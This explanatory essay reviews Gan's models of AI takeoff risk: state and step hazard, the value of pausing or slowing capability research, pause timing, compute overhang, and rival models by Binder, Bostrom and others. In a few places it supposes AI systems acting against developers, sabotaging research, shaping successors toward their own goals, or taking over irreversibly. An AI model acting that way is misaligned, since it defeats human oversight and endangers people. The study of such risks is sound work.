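The first term is state hazard. A model in use has new opportunities every month to act against its developer's intentions, so this hazard builds up for as long as the developer operates the model. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained. A developer that takes twice as long to make the same capability gain incurs twice the state hazard and the same step hazard, before counting any protection from knowledge.

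Adding up θ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.386, and a 40 percent probability to H = 0.511.

In this model, the developer controls the arrival date, but catastrophe remains random. Slower research adds months of state hazard, but it also gives knowledge more time to build up before each capability level. The balance between these effects determines the value of a month, which is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. With Gan's numbers, the protection from knowledge outweighs the added state hazard at the usual research shares, and halving the research share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent.

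### The proposals behind the numbers

The main targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the Project is a nonprofit research foundation that wants to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The proposals in the paper concern what the United States could do alone. The team wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development.

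The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A second proposal sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, which removes most of the incentive to pass off capability research as safety research and means auditors don't have to tell the two apart. A third proposal, an alternative to the minimum shares, would let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. This would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

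The Project prefers a cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from inside each company. A company could advance quickly as long as it had a good safety case, and would otherwise have to slow down. The Project concedes that the scheme needs competent assessors, that companies would pressure them, and that a malicious government could abuse it more easily than a rule about compute.

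Gan's targets come from an example for this last scheme. The Project says it is "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example". In the example, there are three leading companies, and at full speed the takeoff period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The risk cap lowers this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Elsewhere in the proposals, the Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and Gan uses this estimate to set a 12-month limit on delay.

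The floors leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. With that share, Gan's formula puts completion at month 33, three months past the limit. The Project also assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of research compute. If the two are counted together as a 10 percent research share, the formula puts completion at month 28, within the limit.

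### Judgments, assumptions and fitted values

The baseline combines inputs with quite different standing.

| Standing | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Judgments in the Project's proposals | 18 months at full speed; 75 percent catastrophe at full speed; about 40 percent under the risk cap; about a year for a rival to catch up; three companies |
| Gan's assumptions | Compute doubles every six months; shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent; square-root returns; research ten times as productive at the end; half of full-speed hazard is state hazard; three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range |
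| Values fitted to the above | Overall research speed; overall level of hazard; σ = 0.086, so that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard |

Some of the assumptions are loosely based on data. Gan reports that the AI company Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and treats this as a fast case. Anthropic's paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of that spending, less than the 45 percent in the model. Safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026.

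The assumption about when the hazard occurs has no such basis, and it makes the end of the period extremely dangerous. At full speed, the catastrophe hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the period to 1.20 a month at completion. If it stayed at that level, the probability of a catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent.

The value of σ matters most for safety work, and it rests on an interpretation of the 40 percent figure. Gan treats the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute stands still. Afterwards the developer follows the full-speed path. The pause itself adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard, because the first model is still fairly safe, and the knowledge gained multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ). To reach 40 percent, σ must satisfy

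0.018 + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

(The 0.018 depends slightly on σ, which the full calculation accounts for.) The result is 0.086. If the pause left a 50 percent probability instead, a month of safety research would remove 5.8 percent of later hazard. If it left 30 percent, a month would remove 11 percent. Changing this illustrative probability by ten points in either direction therefore changes the productivity of safety research by about a third.

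The interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the proposals. The Project wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with the safety work. It objects to fixed compute floors because they add most of their time early. Gan takes the benefit of a regime designed to slow AI late in takeoff and assigns it to a pause at the start. The papers acknowledge that this is a modelling choice, but as a result the Project's 40 percent gives little direct support to the fitted σ.

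The 18-month figure is also uncertain. Gan cites forecasts from the Project's own model whose medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months and whose 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Halving the research share would delay completion by 2.7 months if the full-speed period is 9 months, and by 5.4 months if it is 36 months.

### If the danger is lower

Many people would put the chance of catastrophe well below 75 percent. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The model's probability is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so it should be higher than an estimate that also covers slower takeoffs or no takeoff. Gan therefore regards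 25 percent as a cautious lower case, and assumes that the 12-month pause would reduce it to 10 percent.

A lower probability of catastrophe at full speed does not change any of the dates, since hazard does not appear in the formula for T(x), but it does reduce the benefit of a delay. At 25 percent, cumulative hazard is 0.288, about a fifth of its value at 75 percent. Halving the research share then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 20 percent, and the same cut would lower a 5 percent probability to about 4 percent. Customers wait the same 4.1 months for the most capable AI. The case for slowing therefore weakens as the estimate falls, even though the relative reduction in hazard stays about the same.

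### Limits of the model

All three papers are preprints by Gan and use the same equations and almost all the same numbers, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude, under Gan's direction, derived and checked the algebra, wrote the calibration and simulation code, and edited the drafts. Gan reports having checked all output.

In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. In practice, a developer whose research share is capped could buy more chips to regain its speed, and the formula would then overstate the delay. It could also buy fewer chips if customers had no use for the compute that the cap frees up. Gan argues that this second response would come too late to matter, because developers commit to most purchases years in advance.

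In the baseline, capability research speeds up as compute grows and AI improves, but safety research at a constant share does not. The Project expects smarter AI to help with alignment, which would make σ rise over the period. Gan tests a version in which σ triples, and others in which part of the safety knowledge stops working on stronger models or safety research speeds up with total compute.

Finally, all danger in the model ends with the takeoff period, which is also the only period the Project's 75 percent covers. Gan justifies this assumption by arguing that an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control could help align its successors. If that fails, the danger continues after takeoff, and knowledge gained in the last months would be worth more than in the baseline because it would go on protecting people afterwards.

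## What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model, the value of a month is the hazard that another month of safety research removes, minus the hazard of keeping the current AI running for that month. Unlike the value of waiting, it compares two cases in which AI arrives, but later in one than in the other.

### A short pause

Suppose a developer stops capability research at date t and keeps its current model in use. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains per month, which equals σ at the usual safety share. Let A(t) be the catastrophe hazard that would have built up between t and completion without the pause. The hazard during the pause, w(t), is the state hazard h(F) · e^(−R), since a pause stops the step hazard.

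A pause of length dδ adds w · dδ of exposure. It also adds m · dδ of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by about 1 − m · dδ and so removes mA · dδ. The net saving per month is

v(t) = m · A(t) − w(t).

This assumes that after the pause, the developer follows the same path it would have followed without one, with the same pace and safety share at each capability level. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so when the developer resumes, it must give capability research a smaller share, or that research will go faster than before.

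At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

The exposure hardly matters at this stage. A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

### Longer pauses and the 40 percent

As the pause goes on, new knowledge reduces both the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still. After δ months both have shrunk by the factor e^(−mδ), and so has the value of one more month. Adding up the months gives a total saving of

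[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] · (mA − w).

For a 12-month pause at the start, the bracket is 7.48, so the pause reduces cumulative hazard by as much as 7.48 months at the initial rate would add. Multiplying 7.48 by 0.117 gives a reduction of 0.875. Cumulative hazard therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

Gan fitted σ to the 40 percent figure, so that figure is an input to the model rather than a finding. With σ fixed, the model shows how pauses of other lengths compare.

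| Length of a pause at the start | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 75% |
| 1 month | 1.274 | 72% |
| 6 months | 0.838 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.511 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.199 | 18% |

Each extra month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by less than the month before. But the second six months lower the risk almost as much as the first six (17 percentage points compared with 18), because a given cut in hazard raises the chance of survival more when the remaining hazard is lower. A pause at the start, however long, cannot bring the risk below 2.7 percent, because the first model stays in use while the researchers learn.

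In the formula, the benefit and cost of another month shrink at the same rate, so a pause worth starting is always worth continuing. Gan proves that, if only cumulative hazard matters, the best length is either zero or the longest the deadline allows. Any reason to end a pause must come from outside this calculation, such as a rival catching up or people needing what the AI could do for them.

### How the value falls

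The next table shows the formula's results for later dates on the full-speed path. The last three columns differ in what happens to the compute that capability research gives up and to the usual safety share.

| Start of pause | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w), per month | Value at the usual safety share | Value if research compute moves to safety | Value if all compute serves customers |
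|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 | 0.053 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 | −0.006 |
| Month 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 0.082 | −0.048 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | −0.060 | −0.154 |

At the usual safety share, the value of a month of delay turns negative at month 15.9. If the developer moves its research compute to safety work, learning is 2.16 times as fast and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, learning runs at half its usual speed and the value turns negative at month 14.8.

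The decline comes mostly from the hazard of keeping the current model running during a pause. By month 16 that hazard is 37 times what it was for the first model, while the hazard ahead has fallen by only a third. This assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and that the developer keeps serving customers throughout the pause. If the developer could take its newest model out of use and still study it safely, w would be smaller and late pauses would look better.

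A pause lowers risk if m exceeds w/A. The ratio is 0.2 percent a month at the start, 1.4 percent at month 12, 5 percent at month 15 and 28 percent at month 17. So someone who accepts these hazards but thinks a month of safety research removes only 2 percent of later danger, instead of 8.3 percent, should still favor a pause at month 12 but oppose one by month 15.

### Pausing early or late

These values are all based on the assumptions that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that what researchers learn from an early model fully protects later ones. Both assumptions favor an early pause, whereas the AI Futures Project would put most of the delay late in takeoff.

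Gan tests the choice by placing a 12-month pause at different points on the full-speed path. During the pause, research compute goes to safety, and afterwards the developer resumes the path at its previous pace. In some versions, the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff period. In some, safety knowledge becomes less useful as capability advances, so that only a fraction e^(−d·ΔF) of it still helps after a capability gain of ΔF. With d = ln 2, half of what researchers learn at the start still helps at the end.

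A later pause is better if the extra protection it gives from then on outweighs the protection an earlier pause would have given in the meantime, plus any added danger from pausing with a stronger model.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
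| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Pausing early is best unless stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early also fades. If both are true, the best pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

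Tripling productivity alone doesn't move the best date because, with full transfer, a year of fast learning at the start already removes about nine tenths of all later hazard, leaving little for better research to remove. If half the knowledge fades, the same year removes only two thirds of the hazard at the end. That leaves more hazard for more productive research to remove, and knowledge gained later also has less time to fade.

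Month 9.2 is still fairly early, however. The developer has covered less than a fifth of the capability range, and safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. Because of that gain and the slower fading, pausing then gives the final model about 39 percent more protection than pausing immediately would. The Project has a much more dangerous stage in mind. The choice of date is also worth only three points in this comparison, while the pause itself is worth more than forty.

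The case for waiting is stronger if takeoff is slower. When the full-speed period lasts 36 months, fading alone moves the best start for the pause from month 2.1 to month 21.3. With rising productivity as well, the best start is month 26.1, and the pause lowers risk by 50.0 points instead of 43.8.

A cap on monthly hazard can push the pause later still. In the 18-month takeoff with rising productivity and fading knowledge, if regulators cap hazard at 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. A year of research that starts earlier produces too little lasting knowledge to keep the final models under the cap, and a developer that waits longer has already exceeded it. The best compliant pause starts at month 13.5 and lowers risk by 43.2 points, nearly five fewer than the best pause without a cap. A looser cap of 0.30 allows a pause at month 9.2 again. Under Gan's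 own cap of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind complies, because one at the start would have to last 35.5 months.

Tripling and halving are test values that aren't based on measurements. Whether to pause early therefore depends on how well methods that make today's models safer carry over to much stronger ones, which researchers could at least study.

### Choosing a launch date

Two other models give the planner a reason to stop waiting. In both, the danger from AI comes all at once, when someone deploys the system, and each year of safety work lowers it.

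Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of deployment against the danger that humanity goes extinct from other causes first. Let B be the yearly rate of extinction from those causes. Let P(t) be the chance that deployment at date t causes a catastrophe, falling at rate c. The chance of surviving both dangers is e^(−Bt) · (1 − P(t)). Another year of waiting gains cP and costs B · (1 − P), so the planner should deploy once

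P = B / (B + c).

Like mA − w, this compares learning multiplied by the danger ahead with the danger of waiting. The difference is that AI safety research doesn't reduce B, the danger of waiting. The benefit of waiting does shrink, so at some point waiting stops being worthwhile. In Binder's example, deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background rate is 0.1 percent. Under the condition, the highest acceptable risk is then about 1 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 29 years to fall to that level.

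The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much shorter delays by asking instead what is best for people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes superintelligence could cure aging and extend this to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

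When the planner can choose the date, people's ordinary death rate takes the place of the extinction rate. Let D₀ be this rate before a successful launch (1/40 a year) and D₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Maximizing expected remaining life then gives

P = (D₀ − D₁) / (D₀ + c).

If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the highest acceptable risk is 19 percent. The next table compares the two standards, using Binder's condition with a background rate of 0.1 percent for humanity's survival and the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for existing people.

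| Yearly fall in launch risk | Start at 20% risk, humanity's survival | Start at 20% risk, existing people | Start at 50% risk, humanity's survival | Start at 50% risk, existing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | Launch at once | 170 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 29 years | 8 months | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7.1 years | 2.6 years | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

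The gap comes from whose welfare counts. A death from old age during the delay does not make human extinction more likely, so it has no weight in Binder's condition. For Bostrom, such deaths are the main harm of delay. He gives no weight to people who would be born later, and leaves the analysis from their perspective for future work. The disagreement matters less when safety research is fast, because both planners get most of what they want within a few years.

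When risk falls slowly, the best delay for existing people also depends heavily on the discount rate and on how good life is after AGI. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. The best policy is to launch at once, but with a 3 percent discount rate on future years of life, it is to wait 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. When risk falls by 90 percent a year, the best delay stays between 1.5 and 1.7 years under the same changes.

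The eight-month wait also seems to depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate. Bostrom's model has 2.5 percent of people dying each year from the start, but the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the highest acceptable risk in the 10 percent case falls from 19 to about 6 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, since the death rate of people now alive rises as they age.

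### Fast to capability, then a pause

For many inputs, Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which looks like the opposite of pausing at the start of takeoff. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Part of the difference concerns learning. In a version of Bostrom's model with several phases, a later pause can be worth more, and Gan takes from it the idea that later safety research may be more productive. If researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors, they should save their time for the finished system.

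For people who may die before AI can help them, a month of delay does about the same harm whether it comes early or late, so the delay should come when researchers learn most. In Gan's model, a late month is far more dangerous than an early one because a powerful AI system is already in use. The advice to pause late therefore makes most sense if developers can hold a nearly finished system without much danger while they study it. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to pause earlier, even if early research is less productive.

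A planner who cares only about people now alive may still favor a long pause. Gan's fitted learning rate removes about 64 percent of later hazard a year. If launch risk starts at 75 percent and falls at that rate, the best wait under the condition for existing people is about 3.4 years. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has only one year of delay available, so with these inputs the planner would use all of it.

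### Slowing the whole path

A developer can also gain time by giving capability research a smaller share of compute throughout takeoff. This calls for a different measure, because the delay no longer falls at one capability level. Let H(x) be cumulative hazard at research share x, and T(x) the completion date. Gan defines the value of a month as

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x), where τ(x) = −T′(x).

(This V is unrelated to the planner's position V(t, R) in the general condition.) The numerator is the hazard added by a slightly higher research share, and τ is the number of months that increase saves. Raising the share from 50 to 51 percent brings completion forward by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to cumulative hazard. Dividing gives 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. Lowering the share slightly reduces hazard at the same rate per month of delay.

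This is less than the 0.117 for a pause at the start. Safety knowledge adds 10.8 percent a month to V at this share, slightly less than the 11.9 percent in the pause. But while the pause adds all its time where the model is safest, a lower research share also adds time at the later, more dangerous capability levels, and that exposure subtracts 2.6 percent a month.

| Research share | Length of takeoff | Value of a month (cumulative hazard) | Probability of catastrophe | Points of probability saved by one more month |
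|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 8.3% | 75% | 2.1 |
| 11% | 28 months | 5.0% | 53% | 2.3 |
| 3.1% | 37 months | 2.75% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 0.75% | 12% | 0.7 |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 0.25% | 6% | 0.2 |

The value of a month of delay falls steadily as takeoff gets longer when measured in cumulative hazard. In percentage points, it stays near two until takeoff lasts about three years, then drops. Someone who reads only the third column could conclude too early that further slowing has stopped helping.

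The choice of unit matters just as much when people disagree about the danger. With a 50 percent research share, V is 1.7 percent a month if the full-speed risk is 25 percent, about a fifth of what it is if the risk is 75 percent. In percentage points, the value of a month of delay falls only from 2.1 to 1.3.

A month of delay is worth less when takeoff is faster. With a full-speed period of 9 months and the same 75 percent risk, the knowledge from an extra month is worth 11.0 percent, almost the same as before. But the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so the added exposure subtracts 6.4 percentage points. At a 50 percent research share, the net value is about 4.6 percent a month, compared with 10.4 percent for a 36-month period.

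If researchers learn nothing, σ is zero and V is negative at every research share in the calibration, because slower development only adds exposure. As safety research improves and σ rises from zero, V first rises and then falls.

To see why, consider a danger that the developer faces at date t. By then, safety research has reduced it to a fraction e^(−σt) of its original size. One more month of learning removes about a share σ of what is left, so the benefit is proportional to

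σ · e^(−σt).

The benefit of an extra month of research is largest when σ = 1/t, where σ is research productivity and t is the month of the danger. Researchers learn too little in a month to help much if productivity is low, and their earlier work has already removed most of the danger if it is high. The peak is at σ = 0.059 for a danger at month 17 and at σ = 0.017 for one at month 60. Subtracting exposure moves the peak to a somewhat higher σ, because better research also makes the extra time less dangerous.

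V peaks near the fitted σ of 0.086 when the research share is 50 percent, but at a much lower σ on the slowest paths. Gan finds that raising σ by 10 percent lowers V by only 2 percent at a 50 percent share, but by 33 percent at a 0.06 percent share. Bostrom's best delay also rises and then falls as safety progress gets faster. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. A pessimist about safety research can therefore oppose further delay because researchers would learn too little from it, and an optimist can oppose it because they would soon have little left to fix.

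## When slowing down raises the risk

Delay can increase risk. While people wait for safer AI, they remain exposed to the dangers of existing systems and to every other danger that advanced AI might remove. A pause can also let chips accumulate, so that AI progress is faster once it resumes.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Suppose that safety research yields no knowledge at all. If u is the speed of progress, cumulative hazard in Gan's takeoff model is then

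H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)/u + k(F)] dF.

Slower progress raises the first term, the state hazard, and leaves the second, the step hazard, unchanged. Gan proves that any constant research share below the usual one then increases cumulative hazard, provided state hazard is positive over some range of capability. Moving compute from capability research to safety research is just as harmful in this case, because the safety researchers learn nothing from it and the developer spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

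If there is no learning, and hazards are rescaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, halving the research share raises that chance to 77 percent. Cutting the share to 7.7 percent, which stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months, raises it to about 80 percent. Limiting developers to 21-month-old models for AI research raises it to about 92 percent, because most of the delay then comes late, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

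The objection can hold even if researchers learn something. At the fitted learning rate, halving the research share lowers the risk to 66 percent, so the effect must change sign between zero and that rate. Gan puts the change at 16.3 percent of the fitted rate, for a developer that gives half its compute to capability research and about 15 percent to safety. At the usual safety share, a month of research would then remove about 1.4 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent. Below that level, researchers learn too slowly to make up for the longer exposure.

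Even fast learning isn't always enough. Gan considers a case with no step hazard and the same state hazard h at every capability level. With safety knowledge growing at rate σ, cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫₀ᵀ h · e^(−σt) dt,

and an extra month adds h · e^(−σT), which is positive however large σ is. The final AI is no more dangerous than the first, so there is nothing worse ahead for the research to protect people from. The case for slowing therefore needs later systems to be more dangerous, as well as some learning. If all the danger came from step hazard, slowing would never add risk, and any learning would make it worthwhile.

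One reply to the no-learning case is that it counts against slow progress but not against stopping. In Gan's calibration, running the first model for 49 years builds up as much hazard as the full-speed takeoff does in 18 months. Someone who is sure that safety research will fail, and who cares mostly about the next few decades, should want to stay at that model if rivals would do the same. Gan's analysis excludes this option because it requires the developer to finish by a deadline.

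### Dangers that advanced AI might end

The example with constant rates had AI arriving at rate λ, with a risk on arrival that starts at p and falls at rate a. Now let other catastrophes happen at rate d a year until AI arrives, and suppose that AI ends them if it goes well. The chance that neither event has happened by date t is e^(−(λ+d)t), so total risk is

∫₀^∞ e^(−(λ+d)t) · [d + λ · p · e^(−at)] dt = d/(λ + d) + pλ/(λ + d + a).

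The first term is the chance that another catastrophe comes before AI, and the second is the chance that AI comes first and goes wrong. A small permanent slowdown reduces the total if

p(d + a)/(λ + d + a)² > d/(λ + d)².

If p is 0.5 and λ and a are both 0.1, the two sides are equal when d is about 1.7 percent a year. The next table shows total risk for two values of the average wait, 1/λ.

| Other catastrophes, per year | Total risk with a 10-year wait | Total risk with a 20-year wait | Safest average wait |
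|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16.7% | No limit |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 18.5% | 65 years |
| 0.5% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 25 years |
| 1% | 32.9% | 32.3% | 16 years |
| 1.7% | 37.6% | 40.3% | 10 years |
| 2% | 39.4% | 43.3% | 8.6 years |

A large slowdown stops reducing total risk at a lower value of d than a small one does. For example, doubling the wait from 10 to 20 years raises total risk once d exceeds about 1.1 percent.

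The 1.7 percent threshold applies to a permanent slowdown. At that background rate, immediate arrival would still be worse than waiting, with a risk of 50 percent instead of 37.6 percent. Slowing AI lowers total risk for about the first six years. By then, learning has reduced the risk on arrival to 27 percent, and further slowing raises total risk. Over a permanent slowdown, the early gain and the later loss cancel out. A brief slowdown at the start would lower total risk as long as the background rate, d, was below 4.1 percent a year.

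Published estimates of background risk are far lower. A rate of 1.7 percent a year would mean an 82 percent chance of catastrophe within a century, without any contribution from AI. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes his figures from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 1 in 30, or 0.03 percent a year. Even a one-in-six chance of some non-AI catastrophe this century would amount to only 0.18 percent a year. (These figures are for permanent catastrophes. Someone who counts ordinary deaths, as Bostrom does for people now alive, faces a much higher cost of waiting.)

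McAleese reaches a similar threshold with a simpler calculation. He guesses that superintelligent AI would have carried a 50 percent existential risk if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile unless it adds more than about one point of risk from other causes each year. But another catastrophe only changes the outcome if AI would have gone well, so with AI risk at 50 percent, the yearly chance of such a catastrophe would have to be about 2 percent to add that point.

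The case for slowing down is weaker for someone who thinks AI is less dangerous. If p is 10 percent instead of 50, a small permanent slowdown stops helping once the background rate reaches 0.26 percent a year. If researchers learn nothing, any positive background rate makes slowing harmful.

A constant rate also fits some dangers badly. McAleese is particularly worried about future technologies such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which could suddenly raise risk when they arrive. Suppose such a technology carries a one-time 5 percent risk, which AI would prevent if it came first. If AI risk is 20 percent, a delay that lets the other technology come first must lower AI risk by more than 4.2 percentage points to be worth it. But AI may help people develop these technologies, so slowing AI could delay them too. People can also reduce the risks of pandemics and nuclear war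 without waiting for superintelligence.

### Growth that shortens the dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a more general case for speed, which covers technology as a whole and not only AI. It objects to models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping is also risky, and faster development may reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

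Risk can be split into the part that builds up over time at a given level of technology and the part that comes from moving to the next level. Gan's state and step hazards follow this split. If all the risk is of the first kind, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the total risk.

Slowing down can also raise risk by delaying growth in wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes an "existential risk Kuznets curve", on which risk first rises with development and then falls because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Similarly, in an older model by Aschenbrenner, as summarized in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), growth raises the risk in each year but may leave fewer risky years.

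The risk of moving between levels complicates this. According to the paper, as quoted in the commentary *Strategy* (2026), running the same dangerous experiments earlier leaves their total risk unchanged if the danger per year is proportional to the rate of experimentation. If the danger rises more steeply, faster progress increases the total risk from the experiments. Some finite speed may then be safest, though it is never zero as long as standing still carries any risk.

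The formula for takeoff without learning shows where the safest speed comes from. Suppose that step hazard per month rises with the square of speed. Each unit of capability then carries a hazard of

h/u + k · u,

which is lowest at u = √(h/k), where the two terms are equal. Going half as fast raises the hazard by 25 percent, and so does going twice as fast. In Gan's calibration, state and step hazard are equal all along the full-speed path. So if speed were dangerous in this way and nobody learned anything, the usual pace would happen to be the safest one.

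How far this applies to AI depends on what slows down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a single overall speed of technology, whereas most proposals for AI would slow capability research and let safety research continue. In the constant-rate example, with other catastrophes at 1 percent a year, halving only the arrival rate lowers total risk slightly, from 32.9 to 32.3 percent. Halving the learning rate as well raises total risk to 39.4 percent. Their argument is much stronger against general stagnation, or a pause that also stops safety work, than against slowing capability research alone.

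The wealth mechanism also works only if someone can choose safety on behalf of everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion from 2019, one participant objects that countries, however rich, may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Another thinks the growth model is worth working through but too simple to change anyone's beliefs much. If rivalry causes the danger, growth may give each side more to spend on war and dangerous technology.

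*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a future in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk. Extinction risk rises with consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely in any given year. Whether a planner would still choose this future depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, consumption can improve people's lives only up to a limit, and the planner would almost never accept the risk. When θ is 1 or below, there is no limit, and faster growth makes the risk more attractive to accept. The case for hurrying depends on growth bringing a safe period sooner, but this model has no safe period.

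### Compute that builds up during a pause

A pause stops capability research but not necessarily the delivery of new chips. In Gan's takeoff model, a developer has four times as much compute after a year's pause. If it then returns to its usual research share, it at first advances twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and is still 35 percent faster at the last capability level.

The completion date follows from the research that the developer has to make up. A pause of δ months that starts in month z forgoes

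C = 2^(z/12) · (2^(δ/12) − 1)

on the scale where research accumulated by month t is 2^(t/12) − 1. A capability level that the full-speed developer reaches in month t₀ now arrives in the month t for which

2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C.

For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1. The pause moves completion from month 18 to month 23.2, so the developer covers the whole capability range in the 11.2 months after it ends.

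Critics call this store of unused computing power an overhang. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Critics worry that developers would rush through the most dangerous stages with little time to notice or fix problems.

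Gan shows that the rush can also lower the risk. Suppose once more that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the first model stays in use for another year. The developer then spends less time at every later level, which subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 70 percent. A permanently lower research share has no such benefit, because the developer moves more slowly at every level.

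The pause lowers risk only if powerful models are much more dangerous to keep in use than the first one. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would raise risk, because takeoff would still take longer overall. The pause must also start by month 12.8. After that, holding the current model adds more hazard than faster progress later avoids.

This result depends on the assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed, so that catching up adds nothing to the total step hazard. If step hazard rose with the square of speed instead, the same early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 78 percent. The next table compares these cases, using Gan's equations and a 12-month pause at the start. The risk at full speed without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

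| After the pause | Risk if nobody learns | Risk at the fitted learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at its old pace | 76% | 40% |
| Faster progress, step hazard proportional to speed | 70% | 52% |
| Faster progress, step hazard rising with the square of speed | 78% | 59% |

When researchers do learn, catching up after the pause also raises the risk by reducing the time gained for safety research. By completion, the developer has had only 5.2 extra months of that research instead of 12. Faster progress therefore raises the risk from 40 to 52 percent, even when speed itself adds no step hazard.

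A regulator could prevent the rush by capping the research share at 12.5 percent after a year's pause, so that progress resumes at its old pace. The rest of the compute can serve customers or go to safety research. Lifting all limits when the pause ends would lose a good part of the benefit, even if fast progress is no more dangerous than slow progress.

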